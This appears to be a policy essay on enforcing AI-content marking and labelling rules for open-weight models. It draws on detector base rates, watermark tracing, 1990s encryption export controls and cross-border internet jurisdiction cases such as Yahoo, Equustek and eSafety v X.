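The alternative is to look for traces that generation leaves in the output, such as unusual textures in a picture or typical patterns of word choice in a text. Such detectors could in principle work on the output of any model, including one on a private laptop. The code of practice calls them forensic detection mechanisms and makes them optional. Companies that offer one may limit access to verified experts. According to the European Commission, these mechanisms were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements when the code appeared in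 June 2026.

These detectors have a basic disadvantage compared with watermarks. A watermark's developer chooses a random key and can calculate how often unmarked content would match it by chance. A forensic detector has no key, so its developer can only estimate the false positive rate from samples, which may not resemble the text or picture in dispute. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Liang and others that several text detectors were biased against non-native English speakers. They also quote OpenAI's 2023 advice to teachers that AI detectors did not work. Both the detectors and the models whose output they are meant to recognise have had three years to improve since then.

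### One detector and a million posts

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time if AI content is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-made posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and an authority uses it to scan a million posts. The share of flags that are right is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of posts that AI made.

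| | 5% of posts AI-made | 0.5% of posts AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made posts | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| AI-made posts flagged | 45,000 | 4,500 |
| Other posts flagged | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 31% |

The detector is identical in both columns. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because almost all the posts in both come from people, but the second column has far fewer AI-made posts to find. A flagged post in that column is more likely to come from a person than from AI, so a false-positive rate of 1% does not mean that a flagged post is 99% certain to be AI-made.

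Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more than raising the detection rate. Catching every AI-made post would raise the share of flagged posts that are AI-made only from 31% to 33%. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, which a test for one particular watermark should have, the authority would expect about one false alarm among some 4,500 flags. But this test would find only content with that watermark.

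A second detector could help too. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 98% of the second-column posts that both detectors flagged would be AI-made. In practice, the mistakes may well be related. For example, two detectors that both mistake formal, repetitive prose for AI output would both wrongly flag a civil servant who writes that way.

An authority could reasonably question someone over a flag that has an 83% chance of being right, but the flag alone would be a poor basis for a fine because about one in six flagged posts, or 9,500 in a scan of this size, would be flagged by mistake. To impose a fine, the authority would need other evidence, such as the original file, an invoice from an AI service or an admission.

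### Tracing an output to a model

Proof that AI made a picture does not by itself show whose AI it was. This is easiest to establish when the picture carries a signed record naming the company. However, under the European Commission's code, companies only have to record that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The code encourages them to name the system and its provider, and makes identifying the underlying model optional.

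A watermark can carry an identifying code, but confirming a suspected source is easier than identifying an unknown one. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests of PixelSeal at its best-balanced setting, every compressed picture contained enough correct digits to confirm the expected code. Only 32% had all 256 digits right, which is necessary for reading an unknown code without error correction. TrustMark's error correction allowed it to recover every code at its default strength, but it also causes TrustMark's false alarms.

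Companies can also keep a registry of fingerprints, which are short descriptions that software calculates from the files they generate, so that they can trace an altered copy back to the original. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the best methods recognised 65% to 75.5% of altered pictures, depending on whether the licence for the training data allowed commercial use. They set the methods to wrongly match one pair of pictures in ten million. With about 99,000 registered pictures, that means roughly one false match in every hundred searches, but with 100 million it would mean about ten false matches per search. The original also has to be in the registry, and a person running an open model at home has no reason to put it there.

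For open models, a watermark in the weights could show that a picture probably came from a certain company's model. In the earlier example, the mark would point to the Japanese developer, whom Article 50 doesn't bind if it released only weights. The mark would not identify the user or the provider of the app they ran, though these are the parties that might have duties. It might not even identify the model reliably, since Gu and colleagues showed that a different model can learn to produce the same mark.

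Some researchers try to recognise the models themselves. A model fingerprint (as distinct from a file fingerprint) is a characteristic pattern in how a model responds, and a provenance test compares two models to check whether one derives from the other. These methods generally require an investigator to ask the model many questions, either directly or through an app that runs it. They might help an authority show that the Lisbon start-up's app runs on the Japanese company's weights. They are much less useful for a single picture on a social network, because thousands of people may have copies of the model that made it.

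### Tracing an output to a user

An online service can connect an output to a customer if it keeps the right records or gives each customer a watermark with a different code. A 16-digit binary code, as in AudioSeal and WavMark, has only 65,536 possible values, too few for a service with a million customers. Assigning codes at random can produce duplicates much sooner. When Kazempourradi and colleagues assigned random 16-digit codes to 200 recordings, two recordings received the same code. A 32-digit code has more than four billion possible values, but more digits have to survive.

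The EU has not required companies to keep such records for this purpose. The European Commission's code states that its section on logging creates no general commitment to record prompts or user interactions. Companies that choose to log outputs must limit how long they keep them and give users some control over what is stored. This protects journalists' sources and ordinary private use, but an authority may find no record even when it knows which service made a picture.

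When someone runs an open model on a laptop, there may be no company to ask for records, and any mark in the weights would be the same in every copy. For the fake rally picture, the best evidence would be on the laptop in Brazil, where the authority might find the prompt, the weights and the original file. But the authority would first have to identify the laptop's owner, probably from the social network's account records, and then get Brazil's help to search it.

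## What happened when governments tried to control encryption software?

Governments have tried before to control a file that anyone with a copy can run. For most of the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. The government lost control of the best-known program almost as soon as its author released it, but still influenced what companies sold for years afterwards.

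### Licences for software

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A State Department official said the US government feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide from American intelligence. Judge Fletcher (1999) quotes the official in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, an appeal ruling on US rules for exporting encryption software.

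The State Department issued the licences until December 1996, when President Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Commerce's export rules did not apply to most other software once it was public, but they still applied to encryption software. Putting it on a website that people abroad could open counted as exporting it, unless the publisher took adequate precautions to keep them out. The European Commission now takes a similar view of a business that posts a deepfake on the open internet.

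Officials commonly let companies export products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but in 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, mostly on ordinary workstations. The version Netscape could sell in the United States used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

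### PGP and the printed book

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting emails and files, in June 1991. Friends uploaded it to the internet, and one marked the posting "US only" at Zimmermann's request, but people abroad downloaded it anyway. By 1992, programmers in other countries were helping to write new versions, so the project no longer depended on anyone the US government could prosecute.

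The government could still prosecute Zimmermann. Customs investigators spent about three years investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence, and prosecutors dropped the case in early 1996 without bringing charges. The investigation did not take PGP out of circulation, but such cases frightened other people. According to Fletcher, Bernstein submitted statements from several people, including Zimmermann, as evidence that the export rules suppressed publication. In one, the law professor Peter Junger described censoring his own work for fear of breaking the rules.

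The rules also exempted print. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version and turned them back into a working program. That year, officials told Junger that the first chapter of a textbook containing encryption code could be exported on paper but might need a licence in electronic form, as Chief Judge Martin (2000) recounts in *Junger v. Daley*. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, which would have closed the loophole but meant requiring export licences for books.

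Exporting an image model on paper would be impractical. A small one has 4 billion weights, which would fill more than 5 million pages at four characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page. Printing is also unnecessary, since the developer puts the file online.

### The Clipper chip

Export licences did not apply inside the United States, where people could use any encryption they liked. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an alternative called key escrow, in which the government would hold a copy of each encryption key. Manufacturers would build the Clipper chip, designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), into telephones. Each chip would have its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of the copy.

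At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number, a 16-bit checksum and the key for that call, which was encrypted with the chip's own key. The receiving chip worked only if the checksum was correct. Investigators with legal authority to listen could read the serial number, collect the two halves of that chip's key and decrypt the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how to use the chip's encryption while defeating its key escrow. The chip checked each block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until the chip accepted one. On a prototype this took less than an hour. The call would go through, but investigators would recover a useless key.

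Clipper was voluntary, so most people could avoid it by not buying it. Few customers besides the government bought it, and the scheme had failed by 1996. Clipper had the same weakness as watermarks on locally run models. Both attach something to every output that benefits a third party and that the user has no reason to want.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption method whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. Source code is the text that programmers write, which a compiler translates into object code that a computer can run. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the source code, an explanation of it in English and, at first, even his academic paper.

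In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, so the licensing rules restricted speech. The rules were a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review a refusal.

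The opinion is much narrower than "code is speech", as people often summarize the case. "We do not hold that all software is expressive," Fletcher wrote. "Much of it surely is not." The panel took no position on whether object code is speech, and its order covered object code only because the judges could not separate it from the rest of the regulations without rewriting them. A licensing scheme with clear criteria, firm deadlines and a right to go to court might have survived.

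On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed its rules. Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that the appeals court sent the case back to the district court in April 2000 without a rehearing. Proceedings continued into 2003, but the 1999 opinion was never binding precedent again.

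Junger wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. In 2000 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code. It did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back for a decision under the new ones. Judge Martin wrote that national security can outweigh this protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the regulation will reduce it "in a direct and material way". That test would be difficult for a government to meet if its adversaries already had the program, as many had PGP by then.

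Neither case settles whether model weights are speech. Judge Nelson, who dissented in *Bernstein*, thought most people wanted encryption code for its function rather than the ideas it expressed. This is even truer of weights, which nobody can read as text. But Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop" of functionality removes constitutional protection, and researchers do publish weights so that others can study them.

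A duty to mark outputs raises a different problem, because people can still publish without asking permission. An American court would probably ask whether the government may force a developer or user to make a disclosure. Fletcher mentions the right against compelled speech only briefly, as one possible objection to encryption controls.

### The relaxation of 2000

By the late 1990s, American companies were losing foreign customers to rivals that could sell stronger encryption, and they lobbied hard against the controls. In January 2000 the Commerce Department issued rules that let companies export most retail encryption products after a review. Source code that was free to the public needed no review, and its publisher only had to send the government a copy or the web address by the time of release.

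Posting the code online still counted as an export, as Martin notes, but the department had changed the consequences. A publisher could not knowingly send the code to certain embargoed countries, but posting it where anyone could download it did not by itself count as knowingly sending it there. Publishers therefore no longer had to control who received the file, which they had never been able to do. Later that year the department extended the exemption to object code compiled from the free source code.

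### What the controls achieved

The controls partly worked. Their aim was to keep strong encryption out of widespread foreign use, and few people in the 1990s sought out PGP and learned to manage their own keys. Most used whatever encryption came with their browser, and companies that wanted to sell browsers abroad had to obey the rules. Even many Americans used the weak international version of Netscape because the strong one was more trouble to get. The controls clearly helped delay the spread of strong encryption, but slow computers and patents did too, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the controls.

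Export controls also did lasting damage. Web browsers and servers had to work with export versions, so programmers built the weak encryption modes into the software and often left them there after 2000. In 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker sitting between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message to request "export-grade" encryption. A website that still supported this would reply with a 512-bit key, which many browsers wrongly accepted. Breaking such a key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. The NSA's public website was among those affected.

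A few weeks later, other researchers reported Logjam, a similar attack on a different way of agreeing on keys, which initially affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. Both attacks relied on weaknesses that American regulators had demanded about twenty years earlier.

This history is encouraging for AI in that a rule binding suppliers can change what most people use, even when anyone determined can get something else. If popular image apps mark their pictures by default, most of their users will probably leave the marks on. There is less reason to expect rules to stop the determined minority, who got PGP from the beginning.

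### DeCSS

American courts upheld a ban on distributing DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, but the file still spread. Film studios had encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS, whose 40-bit keys people have often blamed on the export rules. In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous programmers released DeCSS. American law already prohibited distributing tools that break copy protection, so the studios sued the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted the program.

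In August 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered the magazine to take DeCSS down and to stop knowingly linking to other copies. The magazine argued that an order was pointless because the program was all over the internet. Kaplan replied that a court can stop someone from burning a pasture even if another fire is already coming towards it. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001. It accepted that computer code can be speech, but said the ban was aimed at what the program did.

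Opponents responded by publishing the method as a haiku, on T-shirts and encoded in a prime number. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in January 2003, and an appeal court confirmed the acquittal that December. In a separate California case based on trade secrecy, which the DVD industry brought, an appeals court threw out a preliminary order in 2004 because the program had spread so widely that the method was probably no longer secret. Kaplan's order survived because the law behind it applied regardless of how many copies already existed.

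The ban worked better against companies. In 2004 American courts stopped 321 Studios from selling its popular DVD-copying software, and the firm closed that year. Several distributors of the free operating system Linux left the decryption component out of their standard packages, so users who wanted to watch DVDs had to fetch it separately, which many did with a few typed commands. Users could get around a rule that made app developers switch marking on in the same way, if an unmarked version were as easy to get.

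### Published weights and export controls

When the US government moved to control AI models, it again exempted published material. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), so that companies would store these weights abroad only under strict security. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and required a licence to export their weights to any country. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms that weights freely available to the public were exempt.

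The rule also spared closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from the licence. Restricting a model makes little sense when a better one is free to download. But the exemption also meant that a developer could avoid the licence by publishing the weights for anyone to use. The government never tested this in practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

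In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports (商务部, 2026). The controls would not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. Comments closed on 15 November.

New open-source releases would still need a licence, but the ministry's spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that it would be automatic, with approval more or less on filing, as 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. China would therefore give up controlling files that are already out but keep a checkpoint before each new release, the last moment when a government can stop one. For now the licence looks like a formality, but the government could later make it harder to get. Officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models,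 according to an earlier Reuters report mentioned in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Exporters have to name the recipient and the destination country on the registration form, which must be hard to do for a file that anyone can download.

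Under the draft, providing access to a model through an app, website or API would not count as an export, even if the model used restricted technology, but installing the model on servers abroad generally would. Export officials care most about the model file because they worry about losing the technology itself. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act instead binds the company that runs the service and does not cover one that publishes only weights.

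### How far the comparison goes

Some duties to mark and label AI outputs are easier to enforce than encryption controls were, because they apply to what a tool produces rather than to its movement across a border. Two people can use PGP for years without anyone else reading their messages, but a fake picture of a politician can't do much harm unless people see it. Someone in France will see it, probably on a service that French or EU authorities can reach.

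People who see an AI output may not recognise it as AI-generated, though. A message encrypted with PGP usually starts with a line labelling it as a PGP message, whereas a good deepfake looks like a photograph.

Leaks also matter less for disclosure rules than for export controls. If the aim is to keep strong encryption from a hostile government, a single leaked copy can defeat the effort. With a labelling rule that reaches only advertisers and news sites, their readers can still see which pictures are synthetic, even if hobbyists ignore the rule.

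The encryption controls most closely resemble a duty to put a mark in every set of published weights, which European law does not currently impose. Like those controls, this duty would depend on strangers not changing or replacing a file, and developers outside the country could ignore it. Acting against an image once it appears avoids these problems, but enforcement is difficult if the site showing it is also abroad. Courts had already faced this difficulty with foreign websites by 2000.

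## What happened when countries applied their own law to foreign websites?

In 2000 anyone in France could open an American website, but a French court could not send officers to California to change it. Lawyers had been arguing for several years about whether a country in that position could do anything effective about the site. Output-based jurisdiction depends on the answer, because it also relies on the claim that a country may regulate what its residents see, even if someone abroad made it.

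### Johnson and Post against Goldsmith

In *Law And Borders*, Johnson and Post (1996) argued that territorial law does not fit the internet. In the physical world, the effects of an act are usually strongest nearby, and a border warns travellers that different rules apply on the other side. Online, a website in Belgium affects people in Brazil as much as a Brazilian one does, and visitors rarely know where the server is.

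Johnson and Post expected states that tried to regulate foreign sites to fail, because a determined user could appear to be connecting from another country. They also thought such attempts were illegitimate. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed authority over foreign gambling sites that the state's residents visited. Johnson and Post argued that if Minnesota could do this, so could Singapore or Iraq, and every website would have to obey the laws of every country. They wanted governments to treat the internet as a separate place and let its users make most of its rules.

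Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, replied that the people on both ends of an online transaction are still in some country, and that states had long regulated foreign conduct with substantial local effects. Goldsmith also did not think that websites would have to obey every law in the world in practice. Tobago could pass a law binding all of humanity, but it could enforce it only against people with a presence or assets there, people whose home courts would enforce its judgments, and people it could extradite. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so most people who put something online have little to fear from foreign laws.

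Goldsmith pointed out that a state can still restrain foreign websites by acting on people and equipment inside its borders, including users, internet providers and the banks that handle payments. Such rules only have to make the conduct burdensome enough to reduce it to an acceptable level, even if they don't stop everyone.

Post (2002) answered that scale matters, because rules designed for occasional cross-border disputes may not suit a network where nearly everything crosses a border. Courts have mostly sided with Goldsmith about what states can do, but Johnson and Post's worry about one country setting rules for all the others has proved harder to dismiss.

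### CompuServe blocks the whole world

In late 1995, police searched the Munich office of CompuServe, an American online service, and gave the company a list of more than 200 internet discussion groups they suspected of carrying illegal pornography. CompuServe's servers were in Ohio, but people in Germany could read the groups through them, and the company had a German subsidiary whose staff prosecutors could charge.

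CompuServe could not block the newsgroups only for Germans, so it blocked them for all of its roughly four million customers. After protests, it restored most of the newsgroups within two months and offered customers filtering software instead. Prosecutors still charged Felix Somm, who ran the German subsidiary. A Munich court gave Somm a two-year suspended sentence in May 1998, although by then the prosecutors were asking for an acquittal. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1999 because Somm had no control over the American servers.

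Germany clearly had power over the company, as Goldsmith would have predicted. But because the company couldn't filter by location, Germany also briefly restricted what Americans could read.

### Yahoo and the French users it could recognise

By 2000, filtering by location had become possible, though it was unreliable. That April, two French organisations, the antiracism league LICRA and the Jewish students' union UEJF, sued Yahoo because people were selling Nazi objects on its American auction site. In May, Judge Gomez of the Paris county court ordered Yahoo to make it impossible for people in France to reach these auctions, or any site on its service that defended Nazism or denied Nazi crimes. Yahoo objected that its servers and intended customers were in the United States and that it had no technical means of complying fully.

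Gomez (2000), in *Interim Court Order*, rejected both objections that November. Displaying the objects in France was an offence under French law, and the harm to the two organisations occurred there. Yahoo also knew it had French visitors, because it showed them advertisements in French. The French court could not decline the case just because an American court might refuse to enforce the order.

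Gomez relied on three experts for the technical question. Internet providers assign each device an IP address from their own block of numbers, so a website can often work out a visitor's country from the address. The French association of internet providers reported that about 79% of connections used addresses recognisable as French, and its members served 87% of people who connected from home. Multiplying the two gives 69%, and the experts estimated that Yahoo could identify 70% of French users.

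Many of the others used international providers such as AOL, whose French customers appeared to be in Virginia. Some people deliberately hid their IP address by using websites that replaced it with another. Two of the experts thought Yahoo could identify close to 90% of French visitors to the auction site if it asked visitors it could not place to declare their nationality. The third doubted that so many would tell the truth.

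Gomez gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day. The Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006) reports that in early 2001 Yahoo banned items that promoted or glorified violent racist groups from its auctions for all users, but denied that the French orders were the reason. It adds that an American judge later found copies of *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era coins still on sale. The two organisations nevertheless said they would not ask for penalties if Yahoo kept to its current level of compliance, and the French court never imposed any.

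Meanwhile, Yahoo had sued in California to have the orders declared unenforceable in the United States. A district court agreed in 2001, on free-speech grounds. In 2006 an 11-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ordered the case dismissed without deciding the free-speech question. Six judges voted for dismissal, three because they thought it was too early to decide the case and three because they thought American courts had no power over the French organisations.

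American courts therefore never settled whether the orders could be enforced in the United States, but France got most of what it wanted. Yahoo denied that the orders prompted its change, so it is hard to say how much they contributed. But the company had a subsidiary in Paris, and LICRA and UEJF reserved the right to collect penalties in France if it resumed its earlier practices.

### Defamation where the reader is

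In October 2000 the Dow Jones magazine *Barron's* published an article about Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman, who sued Dow Jones for defamation in the Australian state of Victoria. Dow Jones argued that it had published the article in New Jersey, where its servers were. In 2002 the High Court of Australia unanimously held that defamation occurs where people read the material, which included Victoria because some subscribers had downloaded the article there. Gutnick sought damages only for harm to his reputation in that state.

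Dow Jones warned, much as Johnson and Post had, that publishers would have to consider the law of every country from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe. The judges thought this exaggerated, because people can sue only where they have a reputation to lose, and seldom bother unless they can enforce the judgment somewhere the publisher has assets. Dow Jones settled in 2004 for about A$580,000, including legal costs.

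In 2010, the United States barred its courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or an American court would have reached the same result. A publisher whose assets are all in the United States can now largely ignore a ruling like the one in Gutnick's case.

### Orders with worldwide effect

As location filtering improved, courts began to ask whether filtering was enough. *Google v. Equustek* arose after Equustek, a small Canadian technology company, won court orders against Datalink, a distributor that was passing off Equustek's products as its own. Datalink left British Columbia, ignored the orders and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from search results on google.ca, but Datalink moved its offers to new pages.

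A British Columbia court then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. Google had done nothing wrong, but it sold advertising in the province, which gave the court jurisdiction over it. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in 2017 by seven votes to two, partly because most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada. Google then won an order from a California court that blocked enforcement in the United States. But in 2018 the British Columbia court refused Google's request to lift the original order. The California ruling meant that American law did not require Google to follow the Canadian order, but Google could still follow it without breaking American law.

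In *Google v. CNIL*, the French data protection authority (CNIL) wanted Google to apply the "right to be forgotten" worldwide. This right lets people have certain links removed from searches for their name. CNIL had jurisdiction because Google's French subsidiary sold the advertising that paid for the search engine. Google offered to hide the links, on every version of its site, from people searching in the complainant's country, but CNIL fined it €100,000 in 2016.

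The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2019 that when Google must remove links under EU law, it generally has to do so across the Union but not beyond it. Google also had to prevent people in the EU from reaching the links through foreign versions of its site, or at least "seriously discourage" them. But the court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in a particular case, after weighing privacy against freedom of information. France's highest administrative court cancelled Google's fine in 2020.

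Nine days later, the same court took a broader view in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*. A Vienna court had ordered Facebook to take down a user's post that called an Austrian politician a "corrupt oaf", among other insults, and Facebook had blocked it in Austria. Austrian courts had jurisdiction over harm to her reputation in Austria, and EU rules let them enforce their orders against Facebook's Irish company. The Court of Justice held that EU law allows a national court to order removal worldwide, within the limits of international law. It also held that the order can cover copies and posts with essentially the same content if software can find them. Austria's Supreme Court upheld the order against Facebook in 2020.

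The last part of the ruling is useful for AI-generated pictures because once a court has found a particular fake unlawful, it can order a platform to look for copies. Such an order doesn't help with a different fake, which somebody can make in seconds.

### Australia and the 65 posts

On 15 April 2024, an attacker stabbed a bishop during a sermon in Sydney, and a video of the attack spread on social media. The next day, Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to take all reasonable steps to remove 65 posts containing the video. Under the Australian law, "removal" means that nobody in Australia can see the material. X blocked the posts for users with Australian IP addresses, but people in Australia could still see them with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere. The commissioner therefore obtained a temporary order requiring X to hide the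 posts from everyone.

In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett refused to extend the order. He accepted that the law protected everyone physically in Australia, including VPN users, and that X could easily have justified deleting the posts, as other platforms had. But he reasoned that requiring deletion would let an Australian official decide what people worldwide could see. This would clash with comity, the respect states owe to one another's authority, and Parliament had not clearly asked for it. Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce the order, and Kennett thought courts should hesitate to make orders they cannot enforce.

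The decision was provisional, but no final one followed. According to Britain's Southport Inquiry (2026), the commissioner dropped the case and agreed to set the removal notice aside. X kept the video up outside Australia. In July 2024 a teenager in England searched for it on X minutes before leaving home to murder three girls. British law did not prohibit the video, so only X's own rules, another country's law or a worldwide order could have led X to remove it in Britain.

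X lost one of its disputes with the commissioner. eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* reports that X had to answer questions about its work against child abuse material and pay the commissioner's legal costs. Answering a regulator's questions does not change what anyone outside Australia sees, so it raises fewer problems of comity.

### Following the money

Most offshore gambling firms that took bets from Americans were in places such as Antigua, where their business was legal. American prosecutors could convict operators who came to the United States, as they did in 2000 with Jay Cohen, an American who had returned from Antigua to fight the charges. Other operators could stay abroad, but their customers and many of their customers' banks were in the United States, and those banks could refuse to send payments to the gambling firms.

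In 2002 New York's attorney general persuaded Citibank to decline online gambling payments on its credit cards. Card networks already gave merchants a code for their type of business, so the bank could identify most of these payments automatically. In 2006 Congress applied the idea nationally by requiring banks and payment companies to have procedures for blocking payments for unlawful online bets. It also prohibited gambling businesses from accepting such payments.

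PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company listed on the London Stock Exchange, left the American market at once, although it earned most of its revenue there. Its shares lost more than half their value in a day. In 2009 it agreed to pay American prosecutors $105 million to settle claims about its earlier business.

PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker kept offering Americans poker for money. According to an indictment that prosecutors unsealed in April 2011, they disguised payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls, and found a small bank in Utah that would process them. The government seized their web addresses, and both companies stopped offering Americans games for money. PokerStars paid $731 million in 2012 to settle the case.

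The payment rules drove out several of the largest offshore gambling companies, even without catching every payment, because a gambling site that can't easily collect or pay out money loses most of its customers. Smaller offshore sites still take American bets, some in cryptocurrency, which needs no bank.

### Elephants and mice

The legal scholar Peter Swire sorts these cases by whether the target is an "elephant" or a "mouse", a distinction introduced in *Of Elephants, Mice, and Privacy* (1998) and developed in *Elephants and mice revisited* (2005). Elephants are large organisations with major operations in a country. They are powerful, but they can't hide and will probably have to obey the law. Mice are small, mobile actors, such as someone who runs a pirate site and reopens it on another server as soon as the first one shuts. Stopping even one mouse is hard, and there are usually many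 more.

| Case | Elephant | Mice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompuServe | CompuServe | People posting in the groups | Worldwide block, mostly lifted within two months |
| LICRA v. Yahoo | Yahoo | Sellers of Nazi objects | Ban on most such auctions |
| Dow Jones v. Gutnick | Dow Jones | None | Settlement |
| Google v. Equustek | Google | Datalink | Removal from search results |
| Google v. CNIL | Google | Various sites naming the complainants | Removal within the EU |
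| Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook | Facebook | The user who wrote the post | Order to remove the post upheld |
| eSafety v. X | X | Users who posted the video | Block in Australia only |
| Offshore gambling | Banks, card networks and large gambling firms | Small gambling sites | Large firms left, small ones remain |

In nearly every case in the table, the authority made a large company deal with what small, elusive operators had done. Equustek did pursue the small operator in its case, but got nowhere until it turned to Google. The table probably overstates the law's success, because disputes with small operators seldom produce a judgment. Swire notes that these operators hide their identity and assets and rarely come to court to defend themselves. Even a small company with a known address can be just as hard to enforce against if it has no presence in the country, as regulators have found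 with the face-recognition company Clearview AI and the message board 4chan.

A company's size also did not guarantee that a country could enforce its law beyond its borders. X was, like Google, a large company, and it easily blocked the posts in Australia, but it successfully resisted the demand to block them everywhere else.

### What open weights change

These laws worked best when the defendant had local assets, when an intermediary company could filter by location, and when the authority accepted partial compliance. Open weights affect each condition differently.

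Courts would struggle to enforce an order against a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model or a stranger who fine-tunes it under a username, because neither is likely to have assets in the country where a picture ends up. The original developer may be easier to reach, with offices and customers in many countries. But a court that fined the developer could not make it correct copies on other people's computers, whereas Yahoo could change its auction site for everyone at once. Open weights don't change where social networks, search engines and banks keep their assets, so courts can reach those companies as easily as before.

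Location filtering loses more of its effect when applied to open-weight models instead of websites. A website can check a visitor's IP address at every visit, so anyone evading the block needs a VPN each time. A model host could likewise refuse downloads from France, but a French user could download the file once through a VPN, or get it from a friend, and then run the model without connecting to a server.

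Even if the software on the laptop could check its own location, this would be of little use for output-based jurisdiction, because the output may be seen in another country. In the example of the fake political rally, the software would detect that the user was in Brazil, but not that the picture would appear in France. The social network, however, can tell roughly where its viewers are. It could hide the picture only in France, or show a label only to people there, and so avoid most of the conflict that defeated the Australian commissioner.

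Banks also can't block most downloads of model weights by declining payments, because the downloads are usually free. They can still decline payments to paid apps and online generators built on the same weights, and to people who sell access to fine-tuned models.

An authority can still accept partial compliance when models have open weights, but the gaps it must accept are different. Even by the experts' most optimistic estimate, a filter on Yahoo's auction site would have let about one in ten French users see auctions that French law prohibited. When people avoid a duty to mark AI-generated pictures by running models at home, the unmarked pictures include those from people who most want to deceive. A legislature might accept this for a rule meant to inform the public about ordinary advertising and news. It would find gaps much harder to accept in a rule against child sexual abuse imagery,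 because even one private copy does harm and a platform may never see it.

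## Can the platforms that show the outputs enforce the duties?

The largest platforms have assets in many of the countries they serve, so authorities there can put pressure on them. The platforms can also act on a picture regardless of which model produced it. Rules that bind a dozen of these companies cover a large share of what the public sees online.

A platform receives only an image file and whatever the user chooses to say about it, so it may not know that AI made the image. Labelling laws differ mainly in how much they require the platform to do to find out.

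### Notices and risk duties in the EU

Platforms' binding duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law that covers online services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. No EU law contains a blanket requirement for platforms to label AI-generated content, and the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act only encourage them to preserve marks and labels.

Article 16 of the DSA requires every service that stores users' content to let people report illegal material electronically, and to decide on each report promptly and carefully. The service has no general duty to search for such material. But if a report is precise enough for a careful reader to see that the content is illegal, the service risks liability for leaving it up.

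This procedure works poorly for missing labels, because a moderator can't tell from a deepfake whether the AI Act exempts its maker as a hobbyist. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, cites legal scholars who doubt that a missing label would oblige a platform to remove anything.

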